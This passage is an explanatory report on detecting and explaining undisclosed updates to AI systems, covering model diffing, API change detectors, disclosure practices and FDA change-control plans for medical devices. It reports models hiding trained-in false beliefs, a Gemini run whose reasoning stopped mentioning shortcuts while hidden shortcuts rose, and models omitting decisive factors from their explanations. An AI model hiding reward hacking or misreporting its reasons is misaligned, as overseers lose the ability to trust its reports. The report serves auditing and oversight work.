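They should also fit two trees to different samples of the old version's decisions. Trees are unstable, especially when facts tend to occur together, so two trees for the same version may split on different facts. If these two trees differ as much as the old and new versions' trees do, the comparison is not evidence that a rule changed.

*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) applies a similar standard to explanations of how reasoning models differ from their base models. The researchers build the difference out of understandable parts and measure how much of the reasoning model's performance this recovers. Low recovery means the explanation has left something out.

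### Comparing the insides of two versions

Developers who have the weights can also compare the internals of the two versions, which researchers call model diffing. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers can record the activations for answers with and without a trait such as flattery, and find the direction that separates the two sets. They then measure how far an update has moved the model in that direction. Kaplan describes a monitor of this type that Nghiem and colleagues built using four kinds of training data. It distinguished harmful fine-tuning from harmless fine-tuning almost perfectly on three other kinds of data that were not used to build it. In Kaplan's own experiment, it also detected drift that reasoning had kept out of the model's answers.

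Trait directions require someone to choose the trait first, whereas a crosscoder looks for differences without a list of traits. A crosscoder is a small network that learns to describe both versions' activations using one set of features. A feature that is strong in one version and nearly absent from the other may be something the update added or removed. But *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) warns that some apparent differences come from how researchers trained the crosscoder. In a test on artificial data, one such pattern appeared in one configuration but not in another.

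Crosscoders may also miss the kind of change in the home-care example. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) notes that fine-tuning mainly adjusts abilities a model already has, so if the model began giving weight to children nearby, the change would probably show up as heavier use of an old feature. According to *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), earlier crosscoders are not sensitive enough to find such subtle shifts. Even when a feature looks new, the cause may be the text that researchers ran through the model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes separating the effects of the text from those of fine-tuning by retraining the set of features with only the data changed, then with only the model changed, and finally with both. Features that appear only in the last stage probably come from the fine-tuning.

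A simpler method needs only the scores that each version gives to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Kocher, West and colleagues (*Diff Mining*, 2026) compare these scores on ordinary web text and list the tokens whose scores fine-tuning most often raised. They recommend using about 1,000 passages and comparing the first 30 positions in each. They tested the method on a Llama model that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what AI graders prefer, and then to hide them. The list contained tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs, including "chocolate", which matched a belief that graders favor recipes containing it.

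Such a list gives only topics, so someone still has to work out the rule. The list also included "Kotlin", a programming language, but the belief was that graders penalize one feature of Kotlin code. An auditor would have to guess this and test it with matched cases. The method also requires both versions to divide text into the same tokens, and customers who receive only finished text cannot use it.

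Those customers can still compare answers. Kempf and colleagues did so for two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and found an undocumented change in style. The share of answers containing a table rose from 0.7% to 13.9%. They had less success with a model that had learned in training to assume its user was a woman. Both of their methods found side effects, such as shorter answers, but missed the assumption itself, which rarely showed in answers to the test prompts. Similarly, a new penalty for having a child nearby would stay hidden if no test application mentioned children.

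### Explaining the change itself

Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (February 2026) argue in *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* that an explanation should cover the update itself as well as the old and new versions of the system. They set out ten requirements. For example, the explanation should hold up when testers reword the prompts, be specific to that update, and make predictions that an experiment could refute.

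They illustrated the idea by fine-tuning a small Qwen model on harmful medical advice. As a placebo, they fine-tuned another copy on correct advice. The original model recommended urgent care in 29% of 93 emergencies. The harmful training lowered this rate by 9 to 29 percentage points (95% interval), while the placebo training caused no significant change.

They then measured how much each word in a prompt influenced the answer. In one typical prompt, "headache" had the most influence on the harmful model's answer. Subtracting the original model's figures showed that the influence of "mild" had grown the most, which fits a model that has learned to play down symptoms. This is a good reason to look at both versions, but not to go beyond comparing their explanations, since that comparison is how they found the change.

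The placebo shows that the drop came from the harmful advice and not from medical fine-tuning in general. Copying activations from a late layer of the original model into the harmful one raised the urgent-care rate by 11.8 points. Copying an early layer had no significant effect, and neither did copying the late layer into the placebo model, so the difference at that late layer helps cause the change in behavior. The researchers also traced a harmful answer to similar training examples, one of which told a person with chest pressure spreading to the jaw to wait a few more days.

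Even a careful comparison of two separate explanations would not have established any of this. But these are well-chosen experiments more than a new kind of explanation, and the paper mostly compares its approach with an analysis of the new model alone. The result about "mild" is still the closest to a rule that a patient could dispute.

Ciaperoni and colleagues also consider the objection that testing behavior is enough. They reply that developers can anticipate the next shift only if they have an explanation. This is plausible, but their medical experiment does not test it. Outsiders could meet some of the requirements without seeing inside the model, but the placebo needs an extra version that normally only the developer can make. For the city, this version would be the old system retrained in the same way but without the new records. If the weight given to having a child nearby still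 changed, the new records would not be the cause.

### Why a model's own account is weak evidence

Another method is to ask the language model what it bases its decisions on. Kaplan rejects this as a test for drift because the answer comes from the same weights whose change is in question. Models also leave out factors that affect their decisions. In the loan test by Arcuschin and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4's approval rate was 3.7 percentage points higher for applicants from minority religions than for otherwise identical applicants. When religion changed the decision, the model cited it in only 12.4% of its responses. In one pair, it treated the same level of debt as decisive against one applicant but as outweighed by good credit for the other.

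Some evidence suggests that models can partly report how they make decisions. In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), researchers trained GPT-4o and a smaller version of it to make choices using randomly assigned weights, then asked the models how much each factor counted. The reported weights correlated with the actual weights at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for the smaller model, and training in accurate reporting raised these correlations to about 0.75. Because the weights were random, the models could not have guessed them from common sense. However, *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) points out that training may have stored a fact about the model's preferences, which the model then recalls without observing how it decides. A correlation of 0.54 also accounts for only about 29% of the variation in the actual weights. A model's account is therefore a reasonable source of guesses to test with matched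 cases.

Comparing accounts from before and after an update is riskier still, because training can change the account and the behavior in opposite directions. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts, or ways of earning a high score without doing the task properly, accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the run, language about shortcuts in the reasoning fell by 61%, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

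Anyone who compared only the reasoning from the start and end of the run would have concluded that the model was taking far fewer shortcuts. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model. But in a similar run where the penalty could not reach the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions.

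## Detecting undisclosed updates from outside

The methods described so far work best for someone who can run both versions of a system. A customer, researcher or regulator can usually query only the current version, and the old one may be gone by the time they suspect an update. Detecting that something behind an API has changed now costs them a few dollars a year or less, but finding out whether a decision rule changed still requires test cases and a record of the old version's answers to them.

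### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

The best-known outside study is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, in which Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. The first version of their prime-number test used only primes, and the June model called nearly all of them composite (not prime). Critics, including the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, objected that such a test cannot measure whether a model can tell primes from other numbers. A model that checks nothing would get full marks if it always answered "prime" and zero if it always answered "composite". The result was therefore evidence that GPT-4's behavior had changed, but not that it had lost an ability.

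The figures of 84% and 51% come from a revised test with 500 primes and 500 composite numbers. In June, GPT-4 answered "composite" 98.7% of the time. (The paper gives this total as 99.7%, but its two parts are 49.9% and 48.8%.) The model was right about almost every composite number but only 2.4% of the primes, so its overall score was close to chance.

Accuracy probably fell because the model stopped writing out its reasoning. The prompt told it to reason step by step, but the average answer shrank from 638 characters in March to 4 in June. Without that instruction, even the March version scored only 59.6%, so most of its advantage came from the written steps. Software that relied on this prompt got worse answers in June, even if the model could have done better with a different one.

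Detecting a silent update takes repeated queries to the same model name over time. *ChatLog* (2023), an early attempt, recorded ChatGPT's answers to a fixed set of benchmark questions at monthly and daily intervals. Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared two dated snapshots that OpenAI offered at the same time, so they did not detect a silent update.

### Changes across releases and under one name

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk et al., 2026) reports a large change in behavior under an unchanged alias, "gpt-5-chat-latest". To test whether chatbots encourage delusional thinking, the researchers had one model play a troubled user in 20-turn conversations. GPT-5 then graded the chatbot's replies for harmful behavior, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true, and for helpful behavior, such as pushing back or suggesting outside help. In mid-August 2025, the alias showed about ten times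 as much harmful behavior as helpful behavior. In early October, on the same 14 opening prompts, the ratio was roughly reversed.

GPT-4o's results stayed about the same between the two dates, which makes it less likely that a change in the test caused the reversal. But 14 prompts is a small sample, the August data came from an earlier run of the benchmark, and the study cannot show what OpenAI changed. Although the new behavior was better, a regulator who relied on the August results would have been wrong about the system people were using in October.

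The same study shows why outsiders should test the product people use. OpenAI offers these aliases so that others can evaluate the models behind ChatGPT. Yet GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behavior through the API as on the ChatGPT website, where it suggested outside help 40 times as often. Testing the website was slow because research assistants had to copy every message by hand.

Other researchers have compared moral judgments across releases. According to Kaplan, Naser (2026) tracked moral values across released editions of 14 models in *Tracing moral value drift across large language model generations and their societal implications*. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (2024) reports one of the clearest reversals, in models' answers about whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. On a scale from −1 (always spare passengers)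 to 1 (always spare pedestrians), release 001 of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash scored −0.7 and release 002 scored 0.7. People score about 0.1. Software calling an alias that Google moved from release 001 to release 002 would have started applying nearly the opposite rule.

Such reversals may be unusual. Oliver, Crawley and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the Moral Foundations of Machines*, found mostly stable moral profiles within and across models. But *The Moving Target* (2026) compared three generations of each of four open model families on five trust-related benchmarks, and found much more change between consecutive generations than chance would produce. Those were openly announced new models, so the result is little evidence of how often a provider changes a model's behavior without changing its name.

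### Log Probability Tracking

Running a benchmark every day is expensive. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that one project, DailyBench, tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. The paper's method sends the model a single letter, "x", and asks for one token in reply.

Outside testers can look for updates in a language model's token probabilities without examining its replies. Before producing a token, the model assigns a probability to every possible token, and some APIs return the logarithms of the 5 to 20 highest probabilities. Retraining, compression or a new system prompt will usually shift many of these probabilities slightly, even for a meaningless prompt and even if the most likely token stays the same. The probabilities also fluctuate without an update, because they depend on the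 hardware and on which other customers' requests the server is processing at the same time. Checking whether the values are identical would therefore raise constant false alarms.

The test deals with this noise by averaging:

1. Send "x" ten times on the first date and ten times on the second.
2. For each token, average its log probability on each date. If a token is missing from a reply, use the lowest value in that reply.
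3. Take the absolute difference between the two averages for each token, and average these differences over all tokens.
4. Mix the 20 replies together, split them at random into two groups of ten, and repeat the calculation. Do this many times.

The p-value is the share of random splits that give a difference at least as large as the observed difference.

| Token (invented data) | First average | Second average | Difference |
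|---|---|---|---|
| "X" | −0.40 | −0.52 | 0.12 |
| "The" | −1.60 | −1.45 | 0.15 |
| "Hello" | −2.90 | −2.84 | 0.06 |

The average difference is 0.11. If only 4 of 1,000 random splits produce a difference that large, the p-value is 0.4%, which is good evidence that the two sets of replies came from different systems.

To measure the method's sensitivity, Chauvin and colleagues made 290 altered versions of five small open models by fine-tuning them, adding noise to their weights or deleting some weights. The method could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning on one example, or the deletion of about one weight in a thousand. It was much less sensitive to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on, because each LoRA step changes the model far less.

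They then queried 189 live endpoints (a model as served by a particular provider) every hour for more than four months and flagged 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 were in open-weight models, which customers might expect to be stable because anyone can download the original. Nobody confirmed any of the changes. Lambda and Nebius, two of the hosts, said they could not share details, and two other companies did not reply.

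The main obstacle is access. Only 23% of responding endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many providers, returned log probabilities. A provider can also block the method. In September 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter began rejecting requests for fewer than 16 output tokens, though OpenAI's own API still accepted them.

### Inputs with two nearly tied answers

A later method, B3IT, needs only the text of the answers. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look for what they call border inputs, prompts for which the model's two most likely first tokens are almost tied.

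Their sensitivity depends on temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks among possible tokens. If two tokens have scores that differ by a gap *g* and all others are far behind, the chance of getting the leading token at temperature *T* is:

1 / (1 + e^(−*g*/*T*))

When the two tokens are tied, each appears half the time. If an update gives one of them a lead of just 0.05, its share at a temperature of 1 rises from 50% to about 51%, which would take thousands of queries to notice. At a temperature of 0.01, its share rises to over 99%, and a few queries are enough. If one token already had a large lead, however, the model would give the same answer before and after the update. Chauvin and colleagues prove more generally that, as the temperature approaches zero, small changes become almost impossible to detect on ordinary prompts and very easy to detect on nearly all tied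 ones.

Exact ties should almost never happen in theory, but computers round numbers and servers add noise, so close scores behave like ties. A customer can find prompts that produce these close scores, called border inputs, by sending many one-token prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeping those that get more than one answer. This method found at least one border input on 78% of 131 endpoints. The customer then records 50 answers to each of five border inputs as a reference, and for each later check sends each of the five three more times.

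In its simplest form, the test raises an alarm if a token appears in one set of answers but not the other. With so few later answers, this causes too many false alarms. An unchanged model with two evenly tied tokens will give the same token three times in a row a quarter of the time. Chauvin and colleagues therefore measure how far the mix of answers has moved and average this over the five prompts. If the prompts behave independently, all five will each repeat a single token by chance only about once in 1,000 checks. In live use, the researchers also required a shift to last at least four days.

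One study monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and flagged changes in eight. One of these changes was certainly real, because the host, Together AI, had announced in its changelog that it would redirect requests for an older Mistral model to a larger one. The study sampled cheap endpoints, so the result may not apply to the most expensive models.

### Cost and false alarms

Both methods improve on Model Equality Testing, which Gao, Liang and Guestrin published in 2025. It collects 50-token answers to 25 prompts on two dates and tests whether answers differ more between dates than within the same date. The table gives each method's cost for hourly checks at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices. The detection score is the chance that a comparison involving a real change looks more suspicious than one without a change, so guessing scores 0.5.

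| | Model Equality Testing | Log Probability Tracking | B3IT |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the API must return | Text | Log probabilities | Text |
| Queries per check | 25 prompts, 10 times each | 1 prompt, 10 times | 5 prompts, 3 times each |
| Detection score | 0.67 as published, 0.88 at temperature 0 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Yearly cost | $146 as published, $67 at temperature 0 | $0.14 | $2.20 |

The scores come from two overlapping but different sets of altered models, so small differences between them mean little. The inventors of the two newer methods also ran all the comparisons. Model Equality Testing still has an advantage that the table leaves out, because its longer answers can come from prompts like the customer's own, while a one-letter prompt has nothing to do with loans or home care.

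These scores don't measure how often a method raises false alarms. An hourly test at the usual 5% level would raise about 438 false alarms a year on a system that never changed. For live monitoring, the Log Probability Tracking study instead required a jump of at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's recent average, as well as a large absolute shift. These thresholds should keep false alarms rare but would also miss many of the small changes that the method caught in the laboratory. The true false-alarm rate is unknown because outsiders rarely learn when a provider has changed something.

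### What to run after an alarm

An alarm is evidence that something changed, but the change may not involve a decision rule. One of the 37 suspected changes in the Log Probability Tracking study altered only how the host displayed tokens, not their probabilities, probably after a minor software change. New chips or serving software can also set off an alarm, and these changes can be harmless or serious. In 2025, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic made some of Claude's answers worse for weeks and affected 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests at their peak.

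The absence of an alarm is also weak evidence that nothing has changed. A new filter that acts only on medical questions will not affect the answer to "x", and neither will a router that sends only difficult requests to a different model. A provider could also recognize the monitoring prompt and keep its answer constant. Outsiders should therefore run their real test cases on a regular schedule and after every alarm.

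Suppose the detector raises an alarm about the hosted model used in the city's home-care system. Staff should first repeat the check and look at the provider's changelog, then send the model their fixed set of applications and compare the decisions with those on file, using the paired statistics described earlier. This works only if they saved the old decisions, from at least two runs, before the alarm. Occasionally they can still reach the old version elsewhere. For example, Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API in April 2026, but Amazon's Bedrock service listed it until September.

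The old runs should come from different days. When Kaplan tested an unmodified Qwen model on a later server, its score on the self-interest questions was 2.8 points lower than before, and the 95% interval excluded zero. The difference shrank to 0.3 points when Kaplan left out replies that took no position. An outsider could easily have mistaken this for a change in the model. Staff should count such replies separately and be cautious about shifts of only a few points. It also helps rule out faults in the test to send the same cases to a second model that should not have changed, as Kirgis and colleagues did with GPT-4o.

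As when comparing versions, staff should report results by type of case, state the minimum detectable change, and test with reasoning both on and off if the API allows it.

Wording needs checking too, because a change in how a model answers can look like a change in what it favors. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, asked models whether they approved of an action in a moral dilemma and, separately, whether they opposed it. With reasoning off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 strongly favored the word "no" and whichever option came last. If an update removed these biases, the results of a test that asked only "Do you approve?" would look like a change in moral outlook. The city should therefore ask both whether to approve an application and whether to refuse it, and swap the order of the options. If the decisions still differ from the old ones, matched pairs can help identify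 the rule that changed.

### Linking safety tests to the model in use

Outsiders would have less to detect if a provider's published tests clearly applied to the model it was serving. Abraham and Bucknall examined how far providers meet this condition in their Silent Updates Scorecard, part of an August 2026 paper that also proposes triggers for disclosing updates. They scored nine AI companies on 29 questions, including ones about version names, changelogs and safety tests. The average was 16.4 out of 37 points, or 44.4%. OpenAI scored highest with 23 points and Meta lowest with 8, although Cohere comes slightly ahead of OpenAI after adjusting for questions that do not apply to Cohere.

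| Practice | Companies out of nine |
|---|---|
| Publish numerical safety results | 7 |
| Document a version name that customers can fix in place | 5 |
| Publish which snapshot each alias points to | 2 |
| Name the exact snapshot tested in a safety evaluation | 1 |
| Let outsiders match the served model to its evaluation | 0 |

Most of these companies publish test results for their models, but outsiders cannot tell which served version the results describe. OpenAI's safety report for GPT-5, for example, gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while customers call dated snapshots such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07". The report does not specify which snapshot produced the results. Only Anthropic names a fixed snapshot, but some of its reported results are the highest scores across several internal versions.

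Changelogs are similarly incomplete. Eight companies keep one, but few use it to describe behavior changes in existing models. The paper's text gives the number as four of the nine, but the score beside that statement is three.

One person scored the companies. The second author checked whether the evidence supported each score but did not score the companies independently, so another rater might reach somewhat different totals. The finding that no company lets outsiders match a served model to its evaluation is more reliable than the rankings, because the researchers searched specifically for counterexamples. The scores measure only what companies disclose, so a company with a low score may still have careful internal controls.

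Legal terms can make outside testing harder still. Abraham and Bucknall count six of the nine companies as restricting benchmarking. Cohere's terms mention it explicitly, while the other five (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI) have broader rules against using their services to compete with them. These broader rules may not stop a university or regulator, but a customer that also builds AI products has reason to worry. Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under such a rule in July 2025, and news reports at the time mentioned benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns.

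Replicate, a company that hosts other developers' models, offers an example of a better link between a version's label and its files. It labels each deployment with a content hash, a short code computed from the files, so changing even one bit produces a different code. A researcher can record the hash during a test and later request the version with that hash, which Replicate keeps available.

A company that keeps its model's weights secret could do something similar. It could compute a hash from the weights, system prompt and filter settings, print it in the safety report, and return it with every answer. Customers would still have to trust the hash, because they cannot compute it from the text they receive, but an inspector with access to the company's servers could check it. Mathematical proofs that an answer came from a particular model would remove the need for trust, but they take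 several minutes to produce for a medium-sized model, according to the Log Probability Tracking study. Until such proofs become practical, cheap change detection could help to check the hashes. If a detector signalled a change while the hash stayed the same, either the hash was false or something it did not cover, such as the hardware, had changed, and the customer could ask the company to explain the mismatch.

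## Approving changes to medical devices in advance

Providers of most AI systems rarely have to announce updates, so outsiders have to look for them. Medical devices are an exception. In the United States, a company usually needs authorization from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it sells AI software that diagnoses or monitors patients, and needs another before it changes that software significantly. The FDA can now also authorize some planned changes in advance, based on a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) in which the company lists the changes and explains how it will test and introduce each one.

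### Why retraining required a new submission

Manufacturers reach the US market by one of three routes. Most AI devices take the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to a predicate, a device already on the market. High-risk devices need premarket approval, a fuller review. The De Novo route is for new kinds of device that have no predicate but pose less risk.

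The manufacturer of a 510(k) device must file again for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and for any major change to the intended use. This is manageable for hardware that changes every few years. But a manufacturer can improve an AI model whenever new patient records arrive, and the retrained model may behave differently enough to need another review. Manufacturers with a better model therefore had to choose between filing again and leaving the older one in hospitals. In December 2024, Healthcare Dive still described the AI devices on the market as "locked", meaning their algorithms could not change over time.

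Manufacturers are the first to judge whether a change is significant. If they decide it is not, they record the change in their own files and release it without a new submission. Predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) cover only changes that would otherwise need a new submission, so they don't protect against a manufacturer underestimating the effects of a small update.

### From discussion paper to statute

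The FDA proposed PCCPs in a discussion paper in April 2019. Congress gave them a firm legal basis in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the main US statute on medical devices. Under this section, a manufacturer needs no new submission for a change consistent with a plan the FDA has approved or cleared. Section 515C applies to every type of device, as officials explained in the FDA webinar *Final Guidance* (2025), and using a plan is optional.

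The FDA then gave detailed advice on AI devices in a 2023 draft and in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). The current version is a reissue from August 2025. It removed references to the Biden administration's AI policy, according to the trade newsletter *RA/QA News Roll* (The FDA Group, 2025). The 2024 version had cited the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and taken its definitions of AI from an executive order. The procedure seems to be the same. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025), a law firm's summary of the reissue, describes the same three-part plan, decision path and six example devices.

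### What a plan contains

A plan has three parts: a description of modifications, a modification protocol and an impact assessment.

The description of modifications lists the changes the manufacturer intends to make. The FDA recommends a short list of specific, testable changes. Retraining a model on new data to reduce false alarms could qualify, but "improving the algorithm" would be too vague. Suitable changes include improving measured performance, adding new sources of input such as another make of scanner, and improving performance for a particular group within the patients the device already serves. The description also states how often updates will happen, whether software or people will carry them out, and whether every hospital will get the same version.

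The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will make and test each change. It covers data, retraining, performance evaluation and the release of the update.

The data rules are meant to keep the test valid. Test cases should represent the device's intended patients and generally come from different hospitals than the training cases. The model's developers should not have access to the test cases. If a manufacturer plans to reuse test cases across updates, the FDA asks how it will stop developers from learning about those cases through repeated results. Such learning could turn the test set into a training target, as discussed earlier.

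For retraining, the protocol identifies which parts of the system may change and what will trigger it, such as collecting a certain number of new cases or detecting drift in incoming data. The manufacturer should also explain how it will avoid affecting the other parts.

Performance evaluation includes the measures, the statistical tests and the acceptance criteria, which are pass marks fixed before testing. The FDA recommends comparing each updated device with both the original and the most recent version, since small losses could otherwise add up. The manufacturer should also check specifications that the update might unintentionally affect. This check is the closest the guidance comes to a search for side effects, but it covers only characteristics already written down as specifications.

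The protocol should also commit the manufacturer to recording any unresolvable failure and withholding the update. A failure doesn't count as unresolvable if an investigation traces it to something unrelated to the plan, and the manufacturer may then test again. Retesting is reasonable if, for example, a hospital supplied corrupted files, but it also gives a bad update more chances to pass. If an update has a 5% chance of passing one test by luck, its chance of passing at least one of three independent tests is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. A regulator who inspects the records should therefore check the number of attempts as well as the final result.

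In the protocol, the manufacturer explains how it will install the update, inform users and monitor performance afterwards. The FDA lists questions for manufacturers to consider, including whether they can return devices to an earlier version, and whether they will run earlier patients' data through the updated model and report clinically meaningful differences. Such a rerun would show which real patients' results had flipped, but a manufacturer can get a plan authorized without promising one.

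The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change, including unintended bias, and the combined effect of the changes. Suppose the maker of a patient monitor plans to support a new brand of sensor and retrain its alarm model. Each change might pass its own tests, but if all the retraining data came from the old sensors, the retrained model might perform worse with the new ones.

Manufacturers have begun to use these plans for updates. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* reports on an update to Fibresolve, which helps to diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The updated version had to meet the same statistical targets for overall sensitivity and specificity as the original. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease who test positive, and specificity is the share of people without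 it who test negative. The manufacturer also had to show that the update was not worse than the previous version by more than a set margin in subgroups of patients.

### Following one update through the process

The FDA illustrates the decision path with invented devices. One is software for intensive care units that reads signals such as heart rhythm and blood pressure and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. Its plan lets the manufacturer retrain the model to reduce false alarms, as long as sensitivity stays within a fixed margin of the original device's.

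The FDA leaves the numbers blank, so suppose the original detects 90% of unstable patients and the margin is 2 percentage points. The manufacturer tests both versions on 2,000 patients who became unstable. The updated version misses 35 patients whom the original detected and detects 25 whom the original missed.

| Invented test result | Original | Updated |
|---|---|---|
| Unstable patients detected, of 2,000 | 1,800 | 1,790 |
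| Sensitivity | 90% | 89.5% |
| Loss of sensitivity | – | 0.5 points |
| 95% interval for the loss | – | −0.3 to 1.3 points |

The interval comes from the standard-error formula given earlier for paired cases. A negative loss is a gain, so the true effect could be anything from a small gain to a loss of 1.3 points, which is still within the margin. Suppose that false alarms also fell by more than chance would explain. The manufacturer then takes these steps:

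1. It checks that the description of modifications lists the change. Retraining to reduce false alarms is on the list.
2. It checks that it followed the protocol's methods and met the acceptance criteria. It did both.
3. It documents the change, updates the label, informs users and releases the new version without a new submission.

This update changes the effective decision rule. The software sounds fewer false alarms but, based on the test, may miss slightly more emergencies. The plan lets the FDA examine that tradeoff before the manufacturer retrains the software, which helps because nobody yet has a finished product to defend.

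In another scenario for the same device, the retrained model has the same sensitivity and false-alarm rate as before, but the manufacturer notices that it can also predict instability before it begins and wants to add prediction to the device's approved uses. The plan contains no methods for testing predictions, so the manufacturer needs a new submission.

Both planned measures stayed the same in this scenario, even though the model had gained an important ability. The change became known because the manufacturer noticed it and wanted to advertise it. The FDA does not discuss what should happen if a company never notices such a change, or notices it and releases the model without the extra claim.

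A change on the list can also require a new submission. In an example about software that recommends ventilator settings, the manufacturer retrains the model as planned but has to use a different reference standard (the method for establishing the correct answer) from the one in its protocol. The plan no longer covers the update because the FDA has not reviewed the new standard, even though that standard may be sound.

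### What binds the manufacturer

If a manufacturer does not or cannot follow its plan, the FDA considers this a deviation. A deviation would generally make the device "adulterated" and "misbranded", legal terms for products that companies may not sell. The FDA can then ask a court to order a seizure or an injunction. Deciding against a planned change, or filing a new submission for it instead, is not a deviation. A manufacturer will generally also need a new submission to alter the plan itself.

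Much of what the FDA has published about PCCPs is advice, and manufacturers may propose another approach that satisfies the law. The table separates the main legal rules from the recommendations.

| Practice | Status |
|---|---|
| A change made under an authorized plan needs no new submission | Law |
| Changes under a plan must keep the device within its intended use | Law |
| The manufacturer must make and document changes under its quality system | Law |
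| The plan should have the three parts and four protocol components described above | Recommendation |
| Tests should compare the update with the original and the latest version | Recommendation |
| The label should mention the plan and describe each update | Recommendation, but the FDA may require labeling needed for safe use |
| The public summary should describe planned changes, tests and performance requirements | Recommendation |

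The recommendations become binding on a manufacturer once they are part of its authorized plan. For example, a company may get a plan authorized without a procedure for returning to an earlier version, but if the plan includes one, the company has to follow it.

The FDA can also set requirements for plans that apply to a whole type of device. When it authorizes a new type through the De Novo route, it sets special controls, which are binding conditions for devices of that type. In a June 2026 order, the FDA (2026) classified a type of quantitative imaging software whose name includes the term "predetermined change control plan".

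### Labels, public summaries and versions

The FDA recommends that a device's label state that the device uses machine learning and has a PCCP, so that users know software updates may change its performance, inputs or use. After an update, the label should describe the change, the evidence for it, the device's current performance and how users will hear about the change. It should not describe changes that are still planned, because users might think the device already includes them.

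Public summaries serve people who do not own the device. They should list the planned changes, testing methods and performance requirements, and explain how the manufacturer will inform users. Manufacturers may leave out trade secrets and confidential commercial information, so a researcher who reads a summary may not learn everything the FDA knew when it authorized the plan.

The rules on versions are stricter than AI companies' usual practice. Each plan has a title and version number, which the FDA cites in the letter authorizing the device. Most devices carry a unique device identifier, and the manufacturer must assign a new one when it introduces a new version or model. A hospital can therefore tell which version it is using, whereas customers of an AI company may see only an alias. But the manufacturer keeps the full test results for an update in its own records, so the hospital can't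 use the identifier to look them up, and the FDA does not normally review them before release.

If the manufacturer later files a new submission for some other change, it should summarize the updates it has already made under the plan. The FDA does not intend to review the adequacy of those updates again, but it needs to understand the current device.

The law also limits how later products can rely on such updates. A competitor that uses the device as its predicate must compare its product with the version that existed before any changes under the plan. An updated version can serve as a predicate only after the FDA has cleared it in a later submission. Without this rule, a company could base a new device on an updated version the FDA had never examined as a finished product.

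### Devices that keep learning

A plan can include updates that software makes automatically, which the FDA also calls continuous learning. The FDA says it will consider such plans, but notes that they are more complex and advises manufacturers to discuss them with the agency early. It also suggests limiting the range of automatic updates. For example, a hypothetical monitor might be allowed to adjust its alarm threshold only between 70% and 75%.

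Testing is a major difficulty. The protocol calls for fresh, representative cases with reliable answers, which clinicians often have to supply. A manufacturer that updates its model once a year can wait for those answers, but one whose model changes every night would have to test a range of possible versions in advance or limit the changes so tightly that one set of tests could cover them all. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* adds that an authorized plan is not blanket permission for autonomous learning, new intended uses or unrestricted replacement of the model.

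Plans can also allow a device to adapt to each hospital. In the ventilator example, the manufacturer retrains its model to suit patients with a particular condition at different sites. Two hospitals could then get different recommendations for the same patient from the same product. The manufacturer's description should specify which local conditions justify a change, and the label should describe changes specific to a site. A researcher would still need to test the product at both hospitals before drawing conclusions about both.

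### How many devices have plans

Few manufacturers have used the new route. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) examined AI devices that the FDA authorized from 2023 to 2025. Of 794 devices, 43 (5.4%) had a plan, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). Dabek and colleagues date the first authorized plan to the third quarter of 2023. But the FDA's June 2026 order gives 24 February 2023 as the date the agency classified imaging software with a plan, so the study may have missed an early case or used a different definition.

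They also checked whether public information about each plan reported four elements.

| Element | Share of plans reporting it |
|---|---|
| List of modifications | 90% |
| Modification protocol | 83% |
| Plan for notifying users | 74% |
| Impact assessment | 72% |
| All four | 72% |

These figures cover only public reporting, so a plan may contain an element that its summary omits. About a quarter of the plans had no public explanation of how users would learn of a change. Among devices with a notification plan, 70% used changes to the label or instructions, 33% used messages in the device's interface, 30% contacted users directly and 18% used release notes. Many used more than one method. Users can easily miss a revised label if nobody points it out, especially on software that a hospital installed years ago.

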